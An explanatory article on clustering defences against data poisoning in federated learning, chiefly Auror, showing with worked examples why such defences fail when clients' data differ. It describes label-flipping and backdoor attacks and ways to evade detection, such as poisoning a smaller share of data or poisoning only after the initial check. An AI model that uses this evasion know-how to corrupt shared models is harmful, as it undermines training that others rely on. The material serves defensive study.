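# Clustering defences against data poisoning in federated learning, and why they depend on how client data are distributed

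## Federated training, poisoned data and differences between clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method for data on mobile devices in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Its uses include predicting the next word in Google's Gboard keyboard and personalising Apple's Siri, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences.

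Because the data never leave their owners, nobody else can check them for tampering. Someone who controls a few participants can corrupt the records they train on, and whoever runs the training sees only the model changes that participants return. One family of defences groups participants by a pattern in those changes and treats one group as malicious. Two early examples make opposite assumptions. Auror (2016) treats participants with similar changes as honest, while FoolsGold (2018) treats those whose changes are too similar as attackers. Which assumption holds depends on how the data are distributed among participants.

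### One round of training

A server holds the shared model, which amounts to a long list of numbers called parameters. The participants are its clients. A round goes as follows:

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client i starts from w and trains on its own nᵢ examples, adjusting the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. It ends with parameters wᵢ.
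3. The client returns its update, Δᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to w and begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, with n for the number of examples that the chosen clients hold together, the last step is

w_new = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ

Suppose one parameter is 0.50. Client A, with 300 examples, moves it to 0.54, and client B, with 100, moves it to 0.46. Weighting the changes by number of examples gives a new value of 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.52. Zhang and colleagues give every client the same weight in their experiments, so the two changes would cancel out and the parameter would stay at 0.50.

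Training schemes differ in how much work a client does before it reports. In FedSGD, the client computes one gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and takes a single step in the opposite direction. Its update is then −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate, or step size. In FedOpt, introduced by Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, the client takes many steps, often over several passes through its data, and sends only the total change in its model's parameters. The server treats the average change as if it were a gradient and applies its own learning rate. When that rate is 1 and both the clients and the server use plain gradient descent, FedOpt reduces to the older FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues use a server rate of 1, so the formula above covers both schemes they test.

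Longer local training reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues distributed handwritten digits to clients at random. They needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but only 20 rounds when each client made five passes over its data in small batches.

At the end of a round, the server has the model it sent out, each client's update and the number of examples each client reports. It usually also has the learning rate and the number of local passes, since clients need common settings. It has no training examples or labels, and it cannot confirm that a client trained as instructed. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates and gives the server only their combination. A defence that compares clients needs the individual updates, so it cannot run on the combination alone.

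### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data of some clients so that the shared model learns something the attacker wants. Malicious clients differ from the others only in their data. They run the normal training program and return the result. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) stress that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and does not have to change the training software.

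Model poisoning, by contrast, manipulates the update itself or the training that produces it. In a sign-flipping attack, the client computes a correct gradient and then reverses it, which pushes the shared model in the wrong direction. Most attacks of this sort are meant to ruin the model's overall performance, whereas data poisoning is usually meant to cause one particular error. An attacker can also combine the two by training on poisoned data and then enlarging the update so that it outweighs the other clients' updates. The distinction matters for detection because a reversed or greatly enlarged update may look unusual in itself, whereas an update from poisoned data is the result of genuine training on bad data.

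Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The attacker relabels the images of one class as another without changing the images themselves. In one case that Tolpegin and colleagues test, malicious clients label all their airplane images as birds, and the attacker hopes that the trained model will classify airplanes as birds.

A backdoor attack teaches a model an association that has no effect until an input contains a trigger. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model to recognise simple sketches of ten things, including suns, circles and donuts. The malicious clients painted a small white pattern in the bottom right corner of a fifth of their drawings and relabelled those drawings as donuts. If the attack works, the model still recognises an ordinary sun but classifies a sun with the white pattern as a donut.

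### How clients' data differ

Client i's data follow a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), the probability that an example there has input x and label y. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every example on every client is drawn independently from the same distribution P. In this literature, non-IID means that the distributions Pᵢ differ between clients. McMahan and colleagues describe this contrast in terms of training error. If examples are assigned to clients at random, a client's error function equals the overall one on average; otherwise, it may be an arbitrarily bad approximation.

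IID clients still differ somewhat by chance. A client that draws 600 images from ten equally common classes will hold about 60 of each, give or take seven.

Any distribution of labelled examples can be written as P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y) is how common each class is and P(x | y) describes what its members look like. Under label skew, P(y) varies between clients, so that one holds mostly cats and another mostly trucks. Under feature skew, the inputs look different from client to client, as when two people write the digit 7 differently. Quantity skew means that clients hold different amounts of data. On its own it leaves the data IID, although surveys tend to list it with the other two. A client with 50 examples and a client with 5,000 may both draw from the same distribution.

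Real datasets mix these kinds of skew. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, in which people have distinct handwriting and contribute very different amounts of data. Defences against poisoning have mostly dealt with label and quantity skew, and Zhang and colleagues call feature skew underexplored.

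Most experiments divide an ordinary dataset artificially. A crude way to produce label skew is to give each client only one class or a few. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 digit images by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, which left most clients with only two digits. They called this split pathological and used it as a stress test. It also removed much of the benefit of longer local training. Training with five local passes per round needed 229 rounds on this split, compared with 20 on randomly divided data. FedSGD needed 483 rounds on the same split.

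Dirichlet sampling gives finer control. For each client, the experimenter draws a set of class shares that add up to one, then fills the client with images in those proportions. A single number, the Dirichlet concentration, sets how uneven the shares tend to be. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) uses it to cover the range between two limits. All clients have the same class shares as the concentration grows without bound, and each client holds a single class as it falls towards zero. The shares below illustrate typical draws with five classes.

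| Dirichlet concentration (per class) | Client | Airplane | Bird | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 21% | 19% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 100 | B | 19% | 21% | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.1 | A | 93% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 67% | 31% |

Not all papers define the concentration parameter in the same way, so the same value in two papers can describe quite different data. Hsu and colleagues divide the value among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, a value of 1.0 corresponds to 0.1 per class. Others apply the value to each class directly.

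Both ways of dividing a dataset leave out feature skew because they normally assign the images within a class to clients at random, so one client's cat images resemble another's.

### What an update reveals about labels

Label skew leaves a mark on honest updates, and for one group of parameters the mark follows from a short calculation. A classifier's last layer computes a score zₖ for each class k. The score includes a bias bₖ, a number added whatever the input is. The softmax function turns the scores into predicted probabilities:

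pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual training error for an example with label y, the cross-entropy, is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising bₖ by a small amount raises zₖ by the same amount and leaves the other scores alone. The second term then grows at the rate pₖ. The first term falls at the rate 1 if k is the example's label, and otherwise does not change. So the gradient for bₖ is pₖ − 1 when the label is k, and pₖ when it is something else. Averaging over the client's examples gives

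gradient for bₖ = (average predicted probability of k) − (share of label k in the client's data)

In one step of FedSGD, a client changes the bias for label k by the learning rate times the difference between k's share of the client's data and the model's average predicted probability of k. The bias rises for labels that are more common at the client than the model predicts, and falls for labels that are less common.

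Suppose an untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, and an honest client's data are 60% cats and 40% dogs. The bias gradient is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for cats, 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for dogs and +0.1 for each of the other eight classes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the cat bias by 0.05 and the dog bias by 0.03, and lowers each of the others by 0.01. A server that has the learning rate can recover the 60% and 40% from this update. The formula uses the shares of labels in the client's files, so a flipped label counts exactly as a true one does.

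Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, used this to select clients in a setting with no attackers. They derived how the expected bias update depends on a client's label shares, and their server used the updates to estimate which clients held balanced data, so that it could select them more often. Other researchers treat the same signal as a privacy leak. In *Whispers of Data* (2025) and *Fed-Listing* (2026), the server follows the protocol but also infers a client's label distribution from what the client uploads, with the help of some similar data of its own.

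A client's labels become harder to infer from its bias update as training goes on. Once the model has learned something, its average predicted probability for each class depends on the client's inputs, so the server does not know it. When the model's predictions match the client's labels, this average nearly cancels the label's frequency, and the bias update mostly reflects disagreement between labels and predictions. In an example from Perifanis and Pavlidis, a client held five sketches, each of a different class. The five most negative entries of the bias gradient identified four of the five classes. The entry for "line" was slightly positive, although the client held a line, because the model had confidently mistaken the client's triangle for one.

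If the client trains on a small batch, the formula gives the label shares of that batch, which may differ noticeably from those of the whole dataset. Under FedOpt, the formula holds at each local step, but the server receives only the sum of the steps, and the predictions change between them. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) addresses this by using a small dataset at the server to simulate how the predictions change during local training. The method recovers labels well even after several passes, so FedOpt makes the label shares harder to recover but does not hide them completely.

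### Measuring a defence

A defence should keep test accuracy high and the attack success rate low. Test accuracy is the share of untampered test examples that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of targeted test inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. For a label flip from airplane to bird, this is the share of airplanes that the model classifies as birds. For a backdoor, it is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the chosen label.

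Accuracy alone may not reveal a successful attack. When Tolpegin and colleagues had 40% of clients relabel dogs as cats, accuracy over ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, but the model no longer recognised any dogs. In the sketch experiment, a backdoor planted by three of the ten clients had an attack success rate of 21.9%, while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

A low attack success rate does not always mean that a defence worked, either. Perifanis and Pavlidis also had malicious clients relabel circles as donuts, with no defence in place. Three malicious clients out of ten, which held 64% of all the circles, raised the attack success rate to 12.6%. Five malicious clients, which held only 21%, left it at 0.6%, the rate at which the model mistook circles for donuts without any attack. Under label skew, the choice of malicious clients can therefore determine whether the attack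 has any effect, so a defence's result means little without the undefended attack success rate for the same clients.

When a defence labels clients, its errors can also be counted directly. A false positive is an honest client treated as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious client treated as honest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and a defence rejects 25 clients, 15 of them malicious, it has made ten false positives (12.5% of the honest clients) and five false negatives (a quarter of the malicious ones). With IID data, the ten false positives do little harm, because the remaining honest clients hold the same kinds of examples. With strong label skew, one of the ten may have held most of the examples of some class, and the model then learns that class badly or not at all.

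## Auror: treating the clients that agree as honest

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) designed Auror to find clients with poisoned data using only what the clients send to the server. It compares clients one parameter at a time. Where the clients' values for a parameter form two clearly separate groups, the server treats the larger group as honest. It then removes any client that falls into the smaller group too often.

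### The setting and the attacker

Auror runs on top of the training system in Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015). Before each upload, a client makes one pass over its data (an epoch). The resulting change in each parameter is an update in the sense used here, though Shokri and Shmatikov call it a gradient. The client limits each change to a fixed range and adds random noise, which produces what Shen and colleagues call masked features. The server adds these noisy values to the shared parameters without averaging them. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the upload depends very little on whether any single example is in the client's data.

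Two options in Shokri and Shmatikov's system would interfere with Auror. Clients can upload only a fraction of their values, such as the largest 10%, whereas Auror compares all clients on the same parameter. Shokri and Shmatikov also suggest hiding from the server which client sent which upload, but Auror needs this information to remove a client. Shen and colleagues discuss neither option, and their method makes sense only if clients send complete uploads under a fixed identity.

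The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. These clients can work together, know which learning algorithm the system uses, and can add fake examples or mislabel real ones. They cannot see the other clients' data, so they cannot work out the shared model in advance. The server follows the protocol and does not know which class the attacker wants to relabel or what the new label would be.

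### Two premises

Shen and colleagues base the method on two observations. The masked features preserve the distribution of the training data, whatever that distribution is, and poisoning changes the distribution of certain features, which they call indicative. They conclude that the honest majority will show similar values on the indicative features, while the malicious clients' values will look anomalous.

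The two observations alone don't support that conclusion. If features depend on the data, honest clients send similar features only when they hold similar data. Zhang and colleagues therefore list balanced IID data among Auror's assumptions, along with an honest majority.

Auror also works only above a minimum number of malicious clients. Shen and colleagues expect that fewer clients would affect the features too little to be detected. They write the working range as ε < f < n/2, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total number of clients. ε differs between datasets, so it has to be found for each one.

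### The algorithm

1. For each parameter, the server collects every client's values from the first ten epochs.
2. It divides the clients into two clusters on that parameter alone, using k-means. This procedure starts from two provisional centres, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
3. It measures the distance between the two centres. If the distance exceeds the gap threshold, the parameter counts as an indicative feature. Otherwise the server ignores it from then on.
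4. For each indicative feature, it marks the clients in the cluster with fewer than n/2 members as suspicious.
5. It treats a client as malicious if the client is suspicious on more than 50% of the indicative features.
6. It discards the malicious clients' uploads and trains the model again with the remaining clients.

Shen and colleagues set the gap threshold at 0.02 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.0045 for GTSRB (German traffic signs). They use only the first ten epochs to save computation, since the two kinds of client already differ enough by then.

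In this invented example, clients A, B and C are honest, D and E are malicious, and the gap threshold is 0.02. For simplicity, each client has a single value per parameter.

| Parameter | A | B | C | D | E | Distance between centres | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias for digit 7 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.030 | −0.028 | 0.030 | D, E |
| Bias for digit 8 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.041 | D, E |
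| A weight for digit 8 | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.024 | A, B |
| A hidden-layer weight | 0.0004 | −0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | −0.0001 | 0.0006 | (ignored) |

The first three parameters are indicative features. On the third, client C lies close to the attackers, so the honest clients A and B form the smaller cluster and the server marks them as suspicious. Counting across features corrects this. The server removes D and E, which are suspicious on two of the three features (67%), and keeps A and B, which are suspicious on one (33%).

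K-means always returns two clusters, even when there is nothing to separate, so Auror counts a parameter as indicative only if the gap between the clusters exceeds a threshold. On a parameter that poisoning does not affect, the clients' values form a single cloud. K-means cuts it near the middle, and nearly half of the clients land in the smaller cluster by chance. If many such parameters counted as indicative, honest clients would be in the smaller cluster for almost half of them, close to the 50% limit. If the threshold is too high, no parameters are indicative and the server removes nobody.

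Zhang and colleagues describe a shorter version of the later steps, in which the server clusters clients on the selected features and keeps the majority. Computation in the first stage grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of clients, so Auror needs less computation than defences that compare every pair of clients.

The noise that clients add also affects the distance between clusters, because it spreads out the honest values. Shokri and Shmatikov limited uploaded values to between −0.001 and 0.001 in their experiments with noise. Values in that range cannot produce a gap of more than 0.02, so Shen and colleagues must have used looser settings. They report neither the limit nor the strength of the privacy guarantee, so it is unclear how much privacy clients can have while Auror still works.

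### Why the final layer gives the attack away

All the indicative features in the reported examples came from the model's final layer. Shen and colleagues say this is because the parameters there influence the result most and therefore change the most, though later work explains it more exactly.

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the gradient for a class's score. This equals the bias gradient derived earlier, which is the predicted probability of the class, minus 1 if the example carries that label. Suppose the model gives a handwritten 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.2 of being an 8. An honest client has the label 7, so its gradients are 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the score of 7 and +0.2 for the score of 8. A malicious client has the same image with the label 8, so its gradients are +0.6 and 0.2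 − 1 = −0.8. The honest client's training step raises the score of 7 and lowers that of 8, and the malicious client's step does the reverse.

Changing the label shifts the gradients for the scores of the old and new labels by exactly 1, in opposite directions, whatever the model predicts. It does not change the gradients for the other eight digits' scores. Each final-layer weight connects a hidden unit to a score, and its gradient is the hidden unit's output multiplied by the score's gradient. The label flip therefore directly affects the gradients of the final-layer parameters for those two classes.

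Jebreel and colleagues add that the contrast should last. Honest and malicious clients agree about the other classes, so the errors on those classes shrink as the model improves. The errors on the flipped images stay large because the two groups keep pushing the model in opposite directions.

In an earlier layer, the flip has a weaker and less regular effect. A hidden unit's error is the sum of the errors for all the classes, each weighted by the unit's connection to that class. Changing a label from 7 to 8 alters this sum by the difference between two connection weights, and these weights are usually small early in training. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) add in *FL-Defender* that early layers mostly extract features shared by many classes and that large models contain many redundant parameters, so an honest and a poisoned update look much alike when compared as a whole.

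The choice of threshold probably contributed as well. When malicious clients relabelled 7 as 8, Shen and colleagues plotted average values for one weight in the first hidden layer and one bias in the final layer. The hidden-layer values were around 0.001 or less and did not distinguish the two groups of clients. The final-layer values were on a scale about ten times larger and separated the groups clearly. Auror applies one gap threshold to every parameter, so a parameter that moves by only a thousandth cannot reach the threshold of 0.02, even if honest and malicious clients differ on it consistently.

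The server relies on a small part of the model. For digits, Auror selected 64 indicative features when malicious clients relabelled 7 as 8, and 67 when they relabelled 1 as 4. For traffic signs, it selected 36 in one attack and 55 in another. The final layer of the traffic-sign model connects 64 units to 43 classes and has 2,795 parameters, including biases, so Auror selected at most 2% of them.

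### Results with fully poisoned clients

Shen and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among 30 clients, 2,000 each. For GTSRB, they chose 39,000 images at random and gave 1,300 to each of 30 clients. Three to nine of the clients (10% to 30%) were malicious.

The attack poisoned far more of each malicious client's data than a plain label flip would. The client kept only its images of one class, copied them until they filled its whole dataset, and labelled them all as the target class. With evenly mixed digits, a client has about 200 images of a given digit, so it would use each one about ten times. A traffic-sign client has only about 30 images of an average class, so it would copy each one more than 40 times.

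The experiments on MNIST covered every combination of original and target digit. Those on GTSRB covered two attacks, one relabelling a bicycle-crossing sign as a wild-animals sign and the other a 20 km/h speed limit as 80 km/h. The table gives attack success rates with and without Auror, and the loss of accuracy compared with a model trained without an attack. The GTSRB columns are for the bicycle sign.

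| Malicious clients | MNIST, no defence: average attack success | MNIST, no defence: average accuracy loss | MNIST, Auror: accuracy loss | GTSRB, no defence: attack success | GTSRB, Auror: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 points | 0 points | 31% | 1% |
| 20% | 91% | 16 points | 1 point | 18% | 2% |
| 30% | 96% | 24 points | 3 points | 79% | 2% |

Auror detected every malicious client in all these settings. Attack success fell below 5% on MNIST, and the retrained model lost no measurable accuracy on GTSRB.

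Success rates for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. With 10% malicious clients and no defence, the model classified 94% of 0s as 6s, but only 3% of 4s as 0s. Shen and colleagues state in their abstract that an attack can reach 99% success by poisoning a tenth of the training data, but that is a best case for the attacker, as the average with 10% malicious clients was 65%.

The models were weak even before any attack. The digit classifier was 86% accurate and the traffic-sign classifier 84%. Shokri and Shmatikov reached 98% on MNIST with a similar type of network trained on all the data in one place, and 88% when clients trained alone on 600 images each. Heavy noise or short training could explain the gap, but Shen and colleagues do not discuss it, so it is uncertain how far their figures apply to a well-trained model.

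The Auror paper also reports detection rates without the corresponding numbers of false positives. It gives two examples instead. In one MNIST attack with 30% malicious clients, two honest clients were each suspicious on three of the 64 indicative features, or about 5%. In a GTSRB attack with 10% malicious clients, two honest clients were each suspicious on two of only nine features, or 22%. All four were well below the 50% limit, though three more suspicious features would have been enough to remove an honest client in the GTSRB example. The small accuracy losses after retraining also suggest that Auror removed few honest clients, but accuracy is a poor check on this when the data are IID.

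### Attempts to evade detection

A malicious client escapes detection if its values are so close to the honest ones that too few parameters exceed the gap threshold. Shen and colleagues tested two ways of achieving this: using fewer malicious clients, and poisoning a smaller share of each one's data.

Using fewer malicious clients did not help the attacker much. On MNIST, Auror still found a single fully poisoned client among 30. On GTSRB, it found a single malicious client 60% of the time, but the attack then succeeded on only 3% of the targeted signs.

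Poisoning less data was more effective. The table shows the MNIST results for an attack that relabelled 5 as 3. Each cell gives the average detection rate, then the average attack success rate.

| Malicious clients | 14% of their data poisoned | 18% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% detected, 21% success | 100% detected, 20% success | 100% detected, 21% success |
| 20% | 0% detected, 34% success | 100% detected, 38% success | 100% detected, 45% success |
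| 30% | 74% detected, 54% success | 100% detected, 69% success | 100% detected, 68% success |

The attack's success rates remain high even where Auror found every malicious client. In the main experiments, retraining without those clients brought the rate below 5%, so the high rates most likely describe the model before Auror removed the malicious clients, and show how well the attack works if it goes undetected.

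With 20% malicious clients, detection fell from 100% to zero when the share of flipped images was reduced from 18% to 14%, a difference of 80 images per client. A fixed threshold tends to produce such a sharp drop because the shift in a client's final-layer update is roughly proportional to the share of flipped images, so a slightly smaller share can bring a whole set of parameters under the threshold at once.

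Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot evade Auror and still reach the goal, because attack success becomes relatively low. Success does fall from the 91% that fully poisoned clients averaged at the same proportion of malicious clients, although that average covers all pairs of digits. But in the case with no detection, the model still read about a third of all 5s as 3s and lost only 3 points of accuracy overall. Whether that is a failure for the attacker depends on the application. A spammer, for example, would probably be satisfied if a third of their messages got through a filter.

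Some of the 34% may be ordinary error, since the model misclassified 14% of digits even without an attack, and Shen and colleagues do not report how often it classified a 5 as a 3. If it had misclassified 14% of 5s, all as 3s, the attack would still account for 20 percentage points.

The results with 30% malicious clients are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. At a poisoned share of 14%, attack success was 54% and average detection was 74%. Auror may have found about three quarters of the malicious clients in each run, or all of them in some runs and few in others. In the second case, the attack would sometimes keep most of its 54% success rate.

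On GTSRB, the pattern was less regular. With 20% malicious clients and half of their data poisoned, detection was 33% and attack success was 31%. When 70% of their data was poisoned, detection rose to 70% but attack success fell to 13%. Results also varied widely within a single setting. With 20% malicious clients and 90% of their data poisoned, attack success ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%. Averages of such scattered results only weakly support a general bound on what an attacker who evades detection can achieve.

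A client with evenly mixed digits that only relabels its own 5s as 3s poisons about 10% of its data, less than the 14% at which detection became unreliable. With 43 traffic signs, relabelling one class of average size poisons little more than 2%. Shen and colleagues did not test shares this low, but on their figures Auror with the same thresholds could well miss a plain label flip, the simplest version of the attack it was designed to stop.

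Such an attack can still do harm. Tolpegin and colleagues wiped out a model's recognition of dogs by relabelling dogs as cats, without discarding or copying any images. They used a different dataset and more attackers, so their result does not show what would happen in Auror's setting, but a low share of poisoned data per client can evidently be enough when many clients take part in the attack.

### Conditions the experiments did not cover

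Shen and colleagues varied how many clients were malicious and how much of their data was poisoned, but not when the poisoning took place. Auror examines the first ten epochs and then retrains with the clients that passed. A malicious client could use clean data during those ten epochs and poisoned data afterwards. The algorithm as described would not catch this unless the server repeated the check.

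They did not test backdoors either. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect backdoors to affect the final layer less than label flipping does, because the malicious client's clean images push the same parameters in the direction that honest clients' data would.

According to the abstract, accuracy is also nearly unchanged when there is no attack, but all the reported results with Auror involve at least one malicious client. Without an attack, k-means still divides the honest clients into two clusters, and only the gap threshold protects them. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tried Auror on a system that learns which programs normally start which others on clients' computers. They found that clustering methods of this type wrongly flagged many honest clients, a serious problem when there was no attack or only one poisoned client. Their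 model was very different from an image classifier, so the finding suggests a weakness in the method but does not show how Auror would perform on MNIST.

The largest omission in the tests of Auror is that no experiment gave honest clients different classes. Shen and colleagues describe no division of the data by class, and their attack assumes that any client can supply images of whichever digit the attacker chooses. The honest clients thus held much the same mix of classes, while each fully poisoned client had one label for all of its data. The tests therefore cannot show whether Auror succeeded by detecting wrong labels or by detecting an unusual mix of labels. Later authors, including Jebreel and colleagues, expect Auror to produce many false positives and false negatives on non-IID data.

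Choosing the gap threshold is also a problem. The value for MNIST is more than four times the value for GTSRB, and Shen and colleagues say only that it depends on the original distribution of the training data, without giving a procedure for choosing it. In an experiment, researchers know which clients are malicious and can check whether a value separates them from the others, but a server in real use doesn't know this and doesn't have the training data either.

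## Why Auror's groups lose their meaning when clients hold different data

K-means finds out which clients sent similar values. To conclude from this that some of them are attackers, Auror needs four further premises:

1. A wide gap between clients' values on a parameter means that some of them trained on poisoned data.
2. The clients form two groups, one honest and one malicious.
3. The smaller group is the malicious one.
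4. One gap threshold separates poisoning from ordinary variation, however the data are spread over the clients.

All four are reasonable if honest clients hold the same mix of classes, but they can all fail if those clients hold different classes, as a small example shows.

In a hypothetical example, thirteen clients with equally large datasets train a digit classifier. Eleven are honest, and two are attackers who relabel all their 1s as 2s. The server examines only the ten biases in the final layer. The model is untrained and gives every digit a probability of 0.1, so a client's gradient for a digit's bias is 0.1 minus that digit's share of the client's labels. Each client computes one gradient over all its data and adds no noise. The gap threshold is 0.05, and a cluster of six or fewer clients counts as suspicious.

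### When every client holds all ten digits

Suppose each digit makes up 10% of every client's images. An honest client's gradient is then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for all ten biases. An attacker that relabels its 1s as 2s has no 1s and twice the usual share of 2s. Its gradient is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for bias 1, 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for bias 2, and 0 for the rest.

On biases 1 and 2, k-means puts the 11 honest clients in one cluster and the two attackers in the other, with the centres 0.1 apart. That exceeds the threshold, so both biases are indicative features. The other eight biases have no gap, so the server ignores them. The attackers are in the smaller cluster on both indicative features, so the server removes only them.

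Chance variation would not change this result. With 600 randomly drawn images per client, each digit's share has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. K-means would split such values into two clusters whose centres are about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.02, apart. Any threshold between roughly 0.02 and 0.1 would work.

### When honest clients hold different digits

Now suppose seven honest clients (the low-digit clients) and both attackers hold only the digits 0 to 4, in equal numbers, while the other four honest clients (the high-digit clients) hold only 5 to 9. The attackers still relabel their 1s as 2s, so 40% of their labels are 2s.

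| Bias for digit | 7 low-digit clients | 4 high-digit clients | 2 attackers | Distance between centres | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 and 4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.200 | high-digit clients |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.200 | high-digit clients and attackers |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.244 | high-digit clients |
| 5 to 9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.200 | high-digit clients |

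All ten biases are indicative features. The four high-digit clients are in the smaller cluster on all ten, so the server removes these clients. The attackers are in the smaller cluster only on bias 1, which is 10% of the indicative features and well under the 50% limit, so the server keeps them.

### Where the premises fail

On nine of the ten biases, the gap would be the same without any attackers. When a client relabels a share q of its images from one digit to another, its gradients for the two biases shift by q in opposite directions. Two honest clients whose shares of a digit differ by q also have gradients q apart for that digit's bias. A gap therefore shows that the labels differ but not why. Final-layer weights have the same problem, because their gradients depend on the labels in the same way.

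Bias 2 has three groups of values, and k-means with two clusters has to merge two of them. It looks for the split with the smallest sum of squared distances from clients to their cluster's centre. If the attackers join the low-digit clients, the joint centre is −0.144 and the sum is

7 × 0.044² + 2 × 0.156² ≈ 0.062

If the attackers have a cluster to themselves, the low-digit and high-digit clients share a centre at −0.027, and the sum is

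7 × 0.073² + 4 × 0.127² ≈ 0.102

The first split is better, so the attackers end up in the majority on the very bias where their data are most unusual.

Which clients are clustered together depends on the sizes of the groups. Merging groups of a and b clients whose values lie a distance d apart adds ab/(a + b) × d² to the sum. The attackers and the high-digit clients are both 0.2 away from the low-digit clients on bias 2, so merging the smaller of those two groups with the low-digit clients adds less to the sum. The attackers would need to outnumber the four high-digit clients to be sure of a cluster of their own.

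K-means can also stop at the worse split if it starts from unlucky centres, so standard implementations try several starts and keep the best result. If it did stop at the worse split, the attackers would be marked suspicious on two of the ten biases and the high-digit clients on nine, so the server would still remove the wrong clients.

The third premise does not follow from the assumption that most clients are honest. An honest majority ensures that the larger cluster is honest only if the honest clients stay together. In the example, 11 of the 13 clients are honest, but they split seven to four, and on most biases the larger cluster consists of the low-digit clients and the attackers.

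Auror tends to group attackers with the clients whose data resemble theirs. If the attackers instead held the digits 5 to 9 and relabelled 5s as 6s, they would be in the smaller cluster with the high-digit clients on nine of the ten biases, and the server would remove all six clients in that cluster. Auror's detection rate would be 100%, but training would lose all the honest examples of 5 to 9.

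The example has only two kinds of honest client, but under Dirichlet sampling every client has its own mix of classes. With ten equally common classes and a concentration of c per class, the standard deviation of one digit's share of a client's data is √(0.09 / (10c + 1)).

| Dirichlet concentration (per class) | Standard deviation of one digit's share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 3 percentage points |
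| 1 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 21 percentage points |

For comparison, relabelling one digit shifts the share by 10 points if the attacker's digits are evenly mixed. In *CONTRA*, Awan, Luo and Li (2021) consider concentrations from 0.1 to 10 per class a better model of real client data than earlier ways of dividing a dataset. As the concentration falls from 10 to 0.1, the variation between honest clients grows from a third of the attack's effect to twice that effect. At a concentration of 10, two clusters of honest clients would be about 0.048 apart, almost at the threshold of 0.05. At 1, they would be far beyond it, and every bias would be indicative even without an attack.

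### When each client holds a single digit

Auror fails in a different way when the data are divided more extremely. Ten honest clients each hold only one digit, with no digit repeated. Three attackers hold only 7s and label them all as 8s. As before, there are 13 clients and the predicted probabilities are 0.1.

A client's bias gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the digit it reports and +0.1 for each of the other nine. On the bias for digit 0, the client with the 0s forms one cluster and the remaining 12 clients form the second, with the centres 1.0 apart. The same happens for every digit except 8, where the smaller cluster contains the honest client with the 8s and the three attackers.

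All ten biases are indicative, and each of the 13 clients is suspicious on exactly one, or 10%, so the server removes nobody. The attackers' bias updates are also identical to those of the honest client with the 8s. Other parameters may reflect the differences between their images, but the biases that separated the clients cleanly in the IID case are of no use here.

Auror's voting rule explains why the outcomes differ. The high-digit clients shared the same unusual mix of labels, so they fell in the minority together on many biases. When each client is unusual in its own way, different clients fall in the minority on different biases, and the 50% limit keeps both honest clients and attackers from being flagged. Real data could produce either result, depending on whether clients with unusual data resemble one another.

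### What this does to the model

The most obvious harm is the loss of honest data. After the server removes the high-digit clients, the model is retrained without any 5s, 6s, 7s, 8s or 9s, so it can classify at most half of a balanced test set correctly. The attack success rate for 1s would not measure this loss of accuracy.

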